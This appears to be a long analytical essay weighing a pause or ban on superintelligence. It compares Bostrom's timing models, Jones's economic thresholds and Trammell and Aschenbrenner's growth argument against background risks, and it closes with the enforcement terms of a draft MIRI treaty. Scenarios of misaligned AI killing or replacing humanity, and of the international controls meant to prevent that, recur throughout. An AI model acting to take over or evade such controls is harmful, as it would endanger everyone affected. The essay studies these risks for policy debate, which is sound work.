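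The model probably makes these waits too short because it assumes a constant death rate. It uses 2.5% a year, since a person facing that risk every year would live another 40 years on average. But most people face a low risk now and a much higher one in old age. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.8% of the world's population. In the worked example, 21% of people die during the 9.4-year wait, whereas about 7% would die at the present rate.

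Replacing 2.5% with 0.8% in the formula lengthens the wait from 9.4 to about 19 years and lowers the risk at launch from 19% to 6%. But 0.8% is too low, because the people alive today will die at a faster rate as they age. The right figure for this example is probably between the two, which would still make a fairly long halt better for people alive today than Bostrom's main results suggest.

### Medicine without superintelligence

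The comparison with surgery assumes that the patient has no other treatment, but Yudkowsky and Soares think there are several. Researchers can keep looking for cures during a ban, with help from narrow AI. People who die before the cures arrive could have their brains preserved, in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Yudkowsky and Soares think even someone who cares only about the sick and dying should prefer these methods to a superintelligence that would probably kill everyone.

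Better medicine lowers *m*₀, so fewer people would die during a wait. If it halved the yearly death rate in the worked example, from 2.5% to 1.25%, the best wait would rise from 9.4 years to about 15, and the risk at launch would fall to 10%. Bostrom writes that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, they might do best to wait 50 years for AI to become safe, since most of them could expect to be alive at the end. Fewer people would die during those 50 years than during a ten-year wait at today's death rates.

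He also models mortality falling to the level he expects after a successful launch. The best pauses then get longer, but not dramatically unless people give the distant future a good deal of weight. He doesn't estimate how likely such a medical breakthrough is. This is a serious gap, because his own example shows that a breakthrough could add decades to the wait. He doubts that one will come soon because longevity research has made slow progress and new treatments need years of trials before they reach billions of people.

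Bostrom's paper leaves out brain preservation. In the discussion that followed, he said that current methods might already work but that hardly anyone uses them. Nobody has yet revived a preserved person, so it is hard to say how far to rely on the method. Preservation is also a better defense of a temporary halt than of a permanent ban. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI capable of making people immortal could almost surely restore someone from a well-preserved brain. If nobody ever builds that AI, preserved people may have to depend on ordinary medicine to revive them.

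### Discounting, quality of life and risk aversion

Few people care as much about their 900th year as about next year. Bostrom's later models allow for this, and also for a better quality of life after a launch and for reluctance to gamble. Applying his formulas to the same example, in which a 50% risk falls by 10% a year, gives these results:

| Assumptions | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
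| Every year of life counts equally | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Later years discounted at 3% a year | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Same discount, life twice as good after launch | 6.7 years | 25% |
| Same discount, life ten times as good after launch | 4.1 years | 32% |
| Same discount, life twice as good, moderate risk aversion | 8.4 years | 21% |

Discounting by itself lengthens the best wait, because it makes the years of life after launch worth less. At 3% a year, 1,400 expected years are worth only about 33 undiscounted ones. If life after launch is much better as well as longer, discounting can instead shorten the wait, since impatient people want the better life to start soon. But even if life after launch were infinitely good, the best wait in this example would be more than three years, because people would still want to improve their chance of reaching it.

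Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. He models this risk aversion by valuing a total of *x* years, adjusted for discounting and quality, at *x*^(1−γ)/(1−γ). The larger γ is, the less each additional year adds. He takes a middle value of γ = 0.26 from health economics. At that value, doubling someone's years makes their life only 1.67 times as valuable, so they would refuse the coin toss.

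This aversion to risk is still mild. Without discounting, it lowers the launch-or-never threshold only from 97% to about 93%. Häggström suspects that most people would think it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in return for a life of a thousand years. If he is right, most people are either far more cautious than Bostrom's figure implies or care about things other than the length and quality of their own lives.

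### When the benefit is money

In Bostrom's models, the prospect of longer lives justifies most of the acceptable risk. The economist Charles Jones reaches a very different answer in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024) for the case where AI mainly makes people richer. In his first model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and society chooses how long to use it. Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times their annual consumption, so they would lose far more than their income if humanity went extinct.

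The result depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which Jones measures with a parameter, γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare, and society should use AI for 40 years. This would make people 55 times richer, at a one-in-three risk of extinction. When γ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk of extinction is 2% instead of 1%, society should not use the AI at all for either value of γ.

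Jones's second model is closer to Bostrom's, with one decision and one immediate risk. He calculates the highest extinction risk worth taking, first for faster growth alone and then for faster growth combined with medicine that halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year. In this model, that doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
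|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or more, consumption can provide only a limited amount of welfare, so even infinite wealth is worth only a small risk. Extra years of life don't lose their value in the same way. Jones discounts the future at an effective rate of 1% a year, in addition to the 1% death rate. Halving the death rate therefore makes the future a third more valuable, enough to justify a 25% risk even without economic growth.

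The case for taking large risks for people alive today therefore depends mostly on longevity. A government that expects AI to bring prosperity but not much longer lives has little reason to accept a risk of more than a few per cent. If it expects lifespans to double, as Jones assumes, it might accept 25 to 30%. That is still far below Bostrom's 97%, because Bostrom assumes a thirty-five-fold increase in lifespan and Jones discounts the later years.

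Jones's calculation includes people not yet born, so it is not purely person-affecting. With γ at 2, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk for infinite consumption alone to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy so much. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%. Future generations would live longer too, and with a constant birth rate there would be more of them. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year, Jones finds that doubling lifespans would justify a risk of up to 50%.

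Like Bostrom's first model, this one treats the choice as now or never. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI while safety research reduces the danger. Tom Houlden's 2024 extension of the paper added the option of a pause, and a correction in August 2025 reported that the original code had missed some cases in which pausing was best.

Jones also gives a reason to distrust such thresholds. His model treats a 10% chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person faces the same risk either way. He notes that many people feel the two should not count equally, and that this could justify more caution. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses a similar measure of risk aversion and warns that it assumes people's willingness to trade consumption now for consumption later also determines how much extinction risk humanity should accept.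 I see no good reason to expect the two to match.

### The old, the sick and the poor

The young and the old can have sharply conflicting interests, which an average does not show. Suppose again that the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. For someone with only five years left to live, Bostrom's basic timing formula gives no wait. For a child with 70 years left, it gives a wait of about fourteen years, by which time the risk would be 11%. A ban that suits the child could deprive the older person of their only chance of a much longer life.

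Bostrom expects people who are poor or miserable to favour an earlier launch too, because they have less to lose and more to gain. Jones makes a similar point about people with low incomes, for whom extra consumption is worth more. Many policy analysts give extra weight to benefits for the worst off. Doing so would further shorten the best waiting time, since the old and the sick are badly off and can't wait for better odds. Populations in poor countries are younger, but Bostrom thinks people there still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

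Whether the old count as worse off than the young depends on whether we compare years left, years lived or total lifespan. If having few years left makes people worse off, the old have a stronger claim and the launch should come sooner. The young have the stronger claim if people who have already lived a long time count as fortunate. Bostrom rejects this second view with the example of a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless one of them receives the only dose of a drug that would extend life to 50. He thinks the 10-year-old doesn't have the better claim merely because she has lived fewer years. He prefers to compare total lifespans. In rich countries, the young can expect to live longer than today's old, so this comparison favours a somewhat earlier launch.

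On another view, a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life, and further years add little. Bostrom admits that this would make the best wait significantly longer, since the young could lose the decades that matter and the old have little left to gain. But he thinks this view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, which found that more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

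The study is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but it doesn't settle whether an 85-year-old's chance of several more centuries should outweigh a child's chance of reaching 70. Someone can want the old to live much longer and still think society should first protect everyone's chance of an ordinary lifespan.

The argument about poverty also assumes that the benefits would reach the poor. Bostrom's paper does not cover most questions about who would gain from a launch. If treatments went mainly to rich countries, the world's poor would face the same risk of extinction for much less benefit, and giving them priority would be a reason to wait.

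### Children and descendants

An old person might personally gain from an immediate launch but want to wait for the sake of a grandchild. Bostrom accepts this and replies that young people also love their parents and grandparents, who can't wait as long. He thinks the two effects roughly cancel out.

That may be true of affection between people who are already alive. But many people also want their families and humanity to continue after them, and no opposing wish offsets this one. If everyone became infertile today but lived out a happy and healthy life, most people would regard it as one of the worst things that had ever happened. Under Bostrom's model, it would count as no loss, since nobody now alive would die any sooner.

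Häggström objects that the paper ignores much of what existing people want. He cares about future generations, for example, but the calculation leaves this preference out. Bostrom said in reply to similar criticism that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as a complete ethics, but thought it worth working out as one part of a more complicated view. He added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live in the distant future, so the view is closer to ordinary politics than its opposite is.

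Governments can care much more about the living and still care about extinction, though, and even a modest concern for descendants makes a longer wait worthwhile. In the example with a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best wait of 9.4 years gives an average of about 910 years of life. Suppose people would give up a tenth of that to make humanity more likely to survive. They would then have reason to support a halt of almost 20 years, about twice as long, which would reduce the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%.

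Bostrom states that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions." He explains that nobody controls the date of superintelligence and that a badly designed pause could do harm in ways the models leave out. In a related passage, he limits the analysis to existing people. Häggström calls that passage a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom distance himself from reckless conclusions. The prospect of policymakers using the paper gives Häggström nightmares.

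I think Bostrom can reasonably study one moral view at a time, and he says clearly that he is doing so. But he also writes, without that qualification, that surgery is the appropriate analogy for developing superintelligence, and readers are more likely to remember the analogy than the appendices. A policymaker who remembered only the analogy could easily conclude that speed saves lives, even though waiting fifteen years or more is better in the same model when the risk is 95% and falls by 10% a year.

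## Other disasters and decline in a world without advanced AI

Bostrom's timing models include the deaths from age and disease that would occur during a halt. Humanity would also remain exposed to nuclear war, engineered plagues and slower kinds of decline, which an aligned superintelligence might prevent. Critics of a ban therefore describe it as trading the one-time risk of building superintelligence for more years of background risk.

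A permanent ban would spare humanity the transition to superintelligence but leave it forever exposed to background risks such as war and epidemics. A temporary ban would postpone the transition and add years of background risk, so people would gain only if the delay made AI safer. Without a ban, wars and epidemics could still happen before superintelligence arrives, and afterwards too unless it prevents them.

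Advanced AI might not prevent other disasters. *AI acceleration* (Faster, Please!) reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who expects superintelligence soon, worries mainly that it will give many people cheap access to new weapons of mass destruction. Even a system that obeyed its users perfectly could make the world more dangerous in this way. The case for going ahead assumes that the protection aligned AI provides would outweigh this danger.

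### When to stop waiting

A simple model of this tradeoff gives a rule for choosing a launch date. In the model, either an aligned superintelligence helps humanity achieve its full potential or humanity goes extinct. The chance of the good outcome is *S* × *p*, where *S* is the chance that humanity survives until the launch and *p* is the chance that the system is aligned when it launches.

Each year of waiting lowers *S* by a proportion δ, which is the background risk, and raises *p* by an amount *p*′. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

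*p*′/*p* > δ.

If another year of research would raise the chance of alignment from 80% to 82%, the proportional gain is 2.5%. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, people should clearly wait. Once another year would raise the chance only from 99% to 99.1%, the gain about equals the background risk, and they should launch.

If the transition risk falls at a steady rate *r*, the best time to launch is when it has fallen to δ/(δ + *r*), where δ is the yearly background risk. In the earlier example, a 50% transition risk falls by 10% a year, so *r* is about 0.105. If the background risk is 0.1% a year, the best time to launch is when the transition risk reaches 0.001/0.106, or about 0.9%, which takes 38 years. Humanity has a 96% chance of surviving that long, so the chance of success is about 95%, compared with 50% for an immediate launch.

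Bostrom's basic model gave a wait of only 9.4 years for the same example, because it counts the 2.5% of people who die in each year of delay. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival should therefore support a halt about four times as long as someone who wants to maximize the lifespans of people alive today.

The model also implies that a permanent ban is always a mistake. If the background risk never falls below some fixed level above zero, humanity is certain to die out eventually, so even a very dangerous launch is better than none. At a risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving for a thousand years is 37%, and for ten thousand years it is about 1 in 22,000.

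But the model gives no weight to the lives people would lead in the meantime. Many people would prefer several centuries of ordinary life to an immediate gamble, even if both were likely to end in extinction. The background risk might also fall without superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares write in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that they think other routes lead to an equally good future.

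A government may be willing to launch much sooner than the rule recommends, because its own survival is less secure than humanity's. If it put its yearly chance of destruction at 1%, it would accept a transition risk of about 9%. Better safety methods could then do harm, because this government would launch if a new method cut the transition risk from 12% to 6%, even though humanity would do better to wait until the risk was below 1%.

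### Growth as a way out of danger

The rule takes the background risk of catastrophe as given, but Aschenbrenner (2020), in *Existential risk and growth*, argues that the risk first rises and then falls as an economy grows. Economists call this inverted U a Kuznets curve and have used it to describe pollution. Humanity may now be in a "time of perils", with technology advanced enough to destroy it but too little wealth to pay for enough protection.

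Aschenbrenner explains the reasoning in *Securing posterity*, an article for the magazine Works in Progress. A poor society spends nearly everything on consumption, so its risks grow with its economy. As people become richer, they value another purchase less and staying alive more, so they put a larger share of their resources into safety. Faster growth raises the danger at first but makes this shift happen sooner. In an early draft of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Aschenbrenner warned that even a short period of stagnation could greatly reduce humanity's future. He also allowed that catastrophe might be unavoidable if a larger economy adds a great deal of risk and research quickly becomes less productive.

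Aschenbrenner later developed the argument with the economist Philip Trammell in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). They distinguish state risk, the risk of living with technologies that already exist, from the risk of developing new ones. State risk is a form of background risk. Their first model assumes that the yearly danger depends only on the level of technology. If the danger added up over all future years is *X*, the chance of surviving indefinitely is *e*^(−*X*).

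In this model, doubling the speed of progress halves the time humanity spends at each level of technology, and so halves the risk it faces there. If progress stops, the danger stays at its present level forever, so *X* becomes infinite and catastrophe is certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924 conditions. The yearly danger might be lower, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and it would not survive repeating them forever.

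Jones, by contrast, counts risk only while society is using AI, so in his first model switching AI off is perfectly safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the good objection that nuclear weapons would still exist.

Their second model adds a government that can give up some consumption to reduce risk. Long-term survival is possible if extra consumption loses value quickly enough (γ greater than 1 in Jones's notation). To illustrate, they set γ at 1.5 and today's risk at 0.1% a year, and choose the other values so that the risk starts to fall in about 25 years. Civilisation then has roughly a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by only 0.7 percentage points.

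On the same assumptions, a halt would lower the chance of survival only slightly. If all technology stood still for twenty years and then advanced as before, *X* would rise by 20 × 0.001, or 0.02, and the chance of survival would fall from 65% to about 64%, a proportional loss of 2%. The halt would make up for this loss if it raised the chance of a safe transition from 50% to slightly more than 51%. Even if superintelligence would have removed every other danger at once, a temporary delay adds only the background risk of the years it lasts.

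The case for speed is much weaker when the danger comes from developing a technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare this to Russian roulette, in which pulling the trigger sooner doesn't change the risk of each pull, but not pulling it avoids the risk. Going faster increases the total risk if projects are more dangerous when run at the same time than one after another, and reduces it if they are less dangerous that way, perhaps because one monitoring system can cover them all. If all the danger comes from development, stopping altogether is always safest.

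Supporters of a ban fear superintelligence mainly because of what could happen when somebody builds it. The argument about state risk therefore gives them a reason not to halt AI development forever, but no reason to build superintelligence quickly.

In the revised *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Some readers have taken the paper as a case against slowing AI. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business executives, claims that people can outrun risk but can't eliminate it by waiting. After the 2024 version appeared, the newsletter *Faster, Please!* suggested that slowing AI might be the biggest risk.

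Neither conclusion follows from the paper. A positive growth rate can still be lower than the present one. The main result also concerns speeding up or slowing down all technology together, whereas a ban on advanced AI would let vaccines, clean energy and most other research continue. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that encouraging vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research. They add that their argument does not count against regulating risky technologies.

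*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* recommends this kind of selective approach, called differential technological development, in which society develops protective technologies before dangerous ones. A ban on AI could be part of that approach, unless the protective technologies depend on advanced AI.

It is also doubtful that rich societies will do enough to make themselves safe. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objected that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear their rivals, and that this fear can persist however rich they become. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that sufficiently bad policy could reverse their result. They cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, though they think this greatly understates the real effort because it leaves out the cost of regulation and work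 with other aims.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) draws a different lesson from economic models in which societies care more about safety as they grow richer. If people will increasingly put safety ahead of growth, safety may already deserve more attention than faster growth. Aschenbrenner's argument also requires that faster growth bring the safer period forward at an acceptable risk.

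That may be false if the peak of the curve is very dangerous. A reader of *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, who had AI in mind, thought that speeding through a high enough peak is probably not a good idea. If the peak had a 50% chance of killing everyone, waiting a century at a background risk of 0.1% a year would be much less dangerous, with a total risk of about 10%. People would still have to cross the peak eventually to escape the background risk, but they could use the century to make the crossing safer.

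### How dangerous the next century would be

Scott Alexander thinks the background risk is far higher than 0.1% a year. In *Pause For Thought*, he estimates at least a 50% chance that within a century, humanity without AI will be either dead or heading for a collapse like Venezuela's. He thinks humanity would most likely wipe itself out with synthetic biology, which could let someone build a pathogen more dangerous than any found in nature. If that doesn't happen, he expects economic and technological stagnation, rising authoritarianism and mob rule, falling birth rates and genetic decline to impoverish the world and weaken its institutions.

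Alexander's 50% is much higher than the 20% chance he gives of AI destroying the world, but the two aren't directly comparable, because a country can recover from a collapse of that kind and humanity can't recover from extinction. He doesn't say how much of the 50% is extinction, and he gives no calculation for the total. He also says he doesn't have to support faster AI development just because 20% is less than 50%.

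Alexander expects the slower problems to take a few generations to reach a crisis. He normally worries little about them because he thinks new technology will change the situation first, but besides AI, the only technology he knows of that could do so is genetic enhancement, which he considers even easier to ban. His estimate is therefore a serious objection to a century-long ban but a much weaker one to a twenty-year ban.

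Some of these dangers, such as falling birth rates, develop slowly. South Korea's fertility rate fell to 0.72 children per woman in 2023, about a third of what a stable population needs. After three generations at that rate, annual births would be about 4% of today's. That would transform the country, but it would take most of a century, and people could respond during that time. Few countries have rates that low.

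Published estimates of extinction or permanent collapse are much lower than Alexander's figure. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six. He gave AI one in ten, engineered pandemics one in thirty, and nuclear war and climate change about one in a thousand each. If these risks are independent, the combined risk from everything except AI is about 7%. Ord warned that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low.

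Trammell and Aschenbrenner's figure of 0.1% a year, or about 9.5% a century, comes from the economist Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate change. It is close to Ord's, but Stern assumed it in order to weigh costs and benefits across generations, so the agreement is weak evidence that either figure is right. Natural disasters account for almost none of the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate, based on how long humans and other mammals have survived, that the chance of such disasters causing human extinction is below one in 870,000 a year.

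The next table applies the rule for when to stop waiting to these estimates. As before, the transition risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. The last row counts all of Alexander's 50% as extinction risk, spread evenly over the century, which makes waiting look more dangerous than he claims.

| Background risk | Best wait | Transition risk at launch | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% a century, from Ord's figures | 40 years | 0.7% | 96% |
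| 9.5% a century, Stern's assumption | 38 years | 0.9% | 95% |
| 50% a century, Alexander's estimate | 20 years | 6% | 82% |

If safety improves this quickly, even the most pessimistic estimate supports a twenty-year halt. With Alexander's own figure of 20% for the transition risk, the best wait is about eleven years. If the transition risk instead starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year, Ord's figures support a wait of almost two centuries. Alexander's estimate supports a wait of about twenty years, but this raises the chance of success only from 50% to 51%.

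Ord's 7% may understate the danger in a world under a ban, because his forecasts for the century include the possibility that AI arrives and helps with other threats. But if AI would mainly have helped people build weapons, a world without it could be safer than his figure suggests.

### Losing one technology without collapsing

One reply to Alexander's pessimism is to imagine telling someone in 1978 that the United States would not build another nuclear power plant until 2023. Nuclear power was supposed to be the energy of the future, so they might have predicted a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state. None of these happened. Regulators made new plants too expensive to build, and the economy grew somewhat more slowly than it might have, while other industries kept innovating.

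Other technologies have stalled without wider disaster. Opposition from scientists and activists prevented even research into geoengineering, which would deliberately cool the climate. Strict rules almost eliminated human challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers to test vaccines. China arrested the one researcher who had genetically modified human babies. On this view, a world without advanced AI would probably get by, with slow improvements in most areas and perhaps fusion power or settlements in space. Alexander's worries are real problems, but none of them poses anything close to a 50% risk of death or dystopia within a century.

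These cases are good evidence that a society can give up an important technology and remain free and fairly prosperous. However, most of the halts have lasted about fifty years or less, so they are weak evidence about a ban lasting several centuries. They also don't show that the risk of other disasters is low. Alexander expects people to use synthetic biology as a weapon whether or not AI is legal, and the Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons after signing treaties against them.

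Several of the cases also show how a restriction can increase other risks. Geoengineering might have protected against severe climate change, and challenge trials could have made some vaccines available sooner. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* argues that people often assume society will stay the same if its technology does. Opponents of nuclear power unintentionally increased coal burning, because people still wanted more electricity when nuclear plants were delayed.

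Something similar could happen under an AI ban. Governments that could no longer rely on AI for military strength might build more nuclear or biological weapons. They might also invest more in vaccines and arms control if they knew that no superintelligence was coming to solve their problems. Whether the risk of other disasters would rise or fall depends on policy, and the history of nuclear power doesn't show which would happen.

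### A war during the pause or replacement by AI

An essay on the many meanings of AI "doom" compares two hypothetical buttons. One pauses AI for thirty years, with a 15% chance of a nuclear war that kills about 95% of people and permanently ends industrial civilisation, because the survivors no longer have easy access to fossil fuels. The other lets development continue, with a 10% chance that AI kills everyone and then settles the universe.

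In the second case, the AI successors have learned from human culture and resemble humans in temperament. The writer values their future at 70% of a future that humans create. If a good human future is worth 1 and the collapse is worth approximately 0, the options compare as follows:

- **Pausing** is worth 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.85.
- **Going ahead** is worth 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.97.

The writer concludes that going ahead with AI is clearly better than stopping, although killer robots would be terrible. Going ahead also has a lower expected death toll among people alive today, at 10% of the population compared with about 14% if AI is stopped.

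The figure of 0.85 leaves out any danger from AI after the pause, so it doesn't depend on whether researchers used the thirty years to make AI safer. If AI is just as risky when development resumes, the expected value of pausing is 0.85 × 0.97, or about 0.82. If AI has become completely safe, it is 0.85. Going ahead has the higher expected value in both cases, because AI risk reduces expected value by only 0.03 in this example, and better safety can't recover more than that.

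The result changes if AI is more dangerous or its successors are worth less. The next table uses the same 15% chance of war during the pause.

| What AI would do without a pause | Going ahead | Pause, same AI risk | Pause, half the AI risk | Pause, no AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of successors worth 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| 10% chance of a worthless future | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
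| 50% chance of a worthless future | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.85 |

If a misaligned AI would leave nothing of value, a pause that halves the risk is better than going ahead whenever the initial risk is above about 26%. Yudkowsky and Soares put the risk far higher and expect a misaligned AI to create nothing worthwhile, so the original numbers presuppose that they are wrong. The writer would also choose the pause if AI replaced people with something of no value. But with the example's probabilities, going ahead would still have an expected value of 0.90 in that case, so this preference must rest on something besides expected value.

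The example also overstates how much going ahead would reduce the risk of war. It assigns the pause a 15% risk of nuclear collapse over thirty years and going ahead none, which assumes that AI would end the danger immediately. If AI made no difference to the risk of war during those years, going ahead would be worth 0.82, the same as a pause that did nothing for AI safety, so any improvement in safety would make the pause better. If AI ended the danger of war after ten years, going ahead would be worth about 0.92.

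The 15% is also very high. At the same yearly rate, the chance of a permanent collapse from nuclear war would be about 42% over a century, more than four hundred times Ord's estimate. Much of the gap probably comes from different views about recovery, since many people who expect a terrible war also expect the survivors to rebuild eventually. The writer offers both the 15% and the 10% as numbers to reason with rather than as forecasts from a detailed model.

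Ord's figures for all dangers except AI imply a background risk of about 2.3% over a thirty-year pause. Suppose AI would otherwise have a 10% chance of leading to a worthless future, and the pause halved that chance. On a scale where a good future is worth 1, pausing would then have an expected value of about 0.93, compared with 0.90 for going ahead, even if going ahead immediately removed all background risk.

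### AI that already exists

A ban on more capable systems would leave existing AI in use, so the background risk of disaster under a ban would differ from that in a world without AI. Existing systems can make some disasters more likely and others less likely, and people will keep finding new uses for these systems.

War is one reason to expect the danger to rise. Autonomous weapons can be cheaper and more lethal than soldiers without being more intelligent than people. The writer who proposed the two buttons expects such weapons to prolong wars and raise casualties while birth rates are falling. Governments might then find machines a better investment than people and do little to stop their populations from shrinking. The writer compares this with the decline in American horses from about 26.5 million around 1920 to 6.7 million in 2023. A treaty against superintelligence wouldn't prevent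 this outcome, because countries with ageing populations are unlikely to give up robots.

The comparison with horses is weak in one important way, because horses couldn't vote, own property or remove a government that neglected them. The point about weapons is stronger, because a ban on only the most capable general systems would do little to slow an arms race in drones, and that race could increase the chance of a larger war.

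In biology, the same software may help one person design a vaccine and another design a pathogen. A ban would prevent attackers and defenders from getting better general models, but both could keep learning to use the ones they had. Attackers may gain more from this at first, since a single release can start an epidemic, while defenders have to detect the disease, produce a treatment and distribute it to billions of people. But much of the defenders' work depends more on money and factories than on smarter AI. Under a ban, governments could still monitor wastewater for new diseases and build spare vaccine capacity. They could also exempt specialised medical AI from the ban.

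Some people who support a pause already weigh AI's help with other dangers. In an exchange under *What is the risk level below which you’d be OK with unpausing AI?*, a participant was inclined to accept a somewhat higher risk because AI could help with climate change and eventually with nuclear war. But they pointed out that getting this help might take several more generations of models, each with its own risk, perhaps one in 10,000. If the background risk is 0.1% a year, a model with a one in 10,000 risk would have to reduce the background risk by a tenth for one year to offset its own risk. A model with a 10% risk of extinction would take at least a century to do so, even if it removed the background risk completely.

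## What enforcing a ban would require

Comparing a ban with the dangers of continuing to develop AI assumes that the ban would hold. Somebody would have to find everyone building advanced AI, in every country, and stop them. Critics argue that an authority able to do this reliably would itself be dangerous. Bostrom warns that governments could create a strong control apparatus to enforce a pause, and that this could make the future more totalitarian.

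According to this argument, enforcing a ban would take more and more surveillance as AI becomes cheaper to build. Today the most capable systems need thousands of specialised chips, housed in buildings that satellites can see. But chips improve, and researchers keep finding training methods that need less computing. A project that takes a large data centre now might later need one room, and eventually only a home computer. As the hardware needed for a dangerous project shrinks, enforcers would have to watch more places and more people. They would also have to watch every country, because one successful project anywhere would defeat the ban. This favours an authority that can overrule national governments. Such an authority might have enough information and force to prevent its own abolition, even after AI had become safe to build.

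In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), a paper about technology in general, Bostrom describes how far enforcement could go. If any small group could use an invention that destroys civilisation by default, he argues, governments could prevent disaster only by watching everyone closely enough to step in before anyone acted, and by cooperating so closely that no country offered a refuge. His most extreme illustration is a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. He accepts that such a system could entrench tyranny.

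As long as building superintelligence takes thousands of chips, enforcing a ban requires less surveillance than it would if people could build it at home. The amount of surveillance needed therefore depends on how quickly the cost of building superintelligence falls and how long the ban has to last.

### The terms of one draft agreement

In November 2025, four MIRI researchers drafted a ban as a treaty with fifteen articles and a commentary on each (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a moratorium on training above a set amount of computing, partly modelled on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the 2025 draft, in which most of the numbers are best guesses, as one example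 of what governments could agree to.

The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, on which each would have a veto. A technical body under a Director-General would handle the details.

The agreement prohibits training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and further training of existing models beyond 10²³. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who also check that the developer uses only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission. The upper limit is low, since DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about three times as many operations. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

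The rules on chips use Nvidia's H100, a processor for AI data centres, as their unit. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s would have to keep it in a registered facility, where inspectors could check how it was being used. Owners would keep their chips and could go on running existing models. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

Better methods would let developers achieve more within these limits, so the agreement restricts research too. Governments would have to control or prohibit work on stronger or cheaper ways of training general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on better AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where former AI researchers work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations.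 Members would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. If the Council called for an inspection of a suspicious site, the host country would have 24 hours to admit inspectors.

Countries that refused to join would get no AI chips or chipmaking equipment from members without special permission. Members could also impose sanctions and visa bans, and as a last resort could take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and destroying data centres by force. The agreement forbids using these actions to annex territory or change a government. A member could leave with a year's notice, but would have to give up its large clusters and chipmaking equipment, and would still face attack if it then tried to build superintelligence. Abecassis presents the agreement as a defensive military coalition, like those former enemies have formed against an urgent shared threat.

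### Whom the rules would reach

Most people in member countries would notice little. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. The main burdens would fall on specialists and on countries that did not join.

| Rule | People it directly affects |
|---|---|
| Limits on training | AI companies and well-funded laboratories |
| Register of chip clusters | Owners of data centres, and universities or start-ups with more than sixteen H100s |
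| Tracking of new chips | A few manufacturers and their customers |
| Limits on research | About 5,000 technical staff at leading AI companies, and perhaps tens of thousands of other researchers |
| Denial of chips to non-members | Potentially everyone in a country that refuses to join |

People in countries that refused to join could lose access to modern phones and laptops as well as AI, because members would also need authorisation to sell them other advanced chips, and the definition is broad enough to include the processors in those devices. Within member countries, chatbot services could be disrupted if inspectors couldn't tell what a data centre was doing, because its owner would have to switch off the AI chips until they could.

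Researchers would face the most personal restrictions. A professor could break the rules by teaching a prohibited method. Scher and colleagues say that penalties may need to be severe, and suggest that governments consider extending crimes against humanity to cover researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence. This would be a serious loss of freedom for the few thousand people at the centre of the field.

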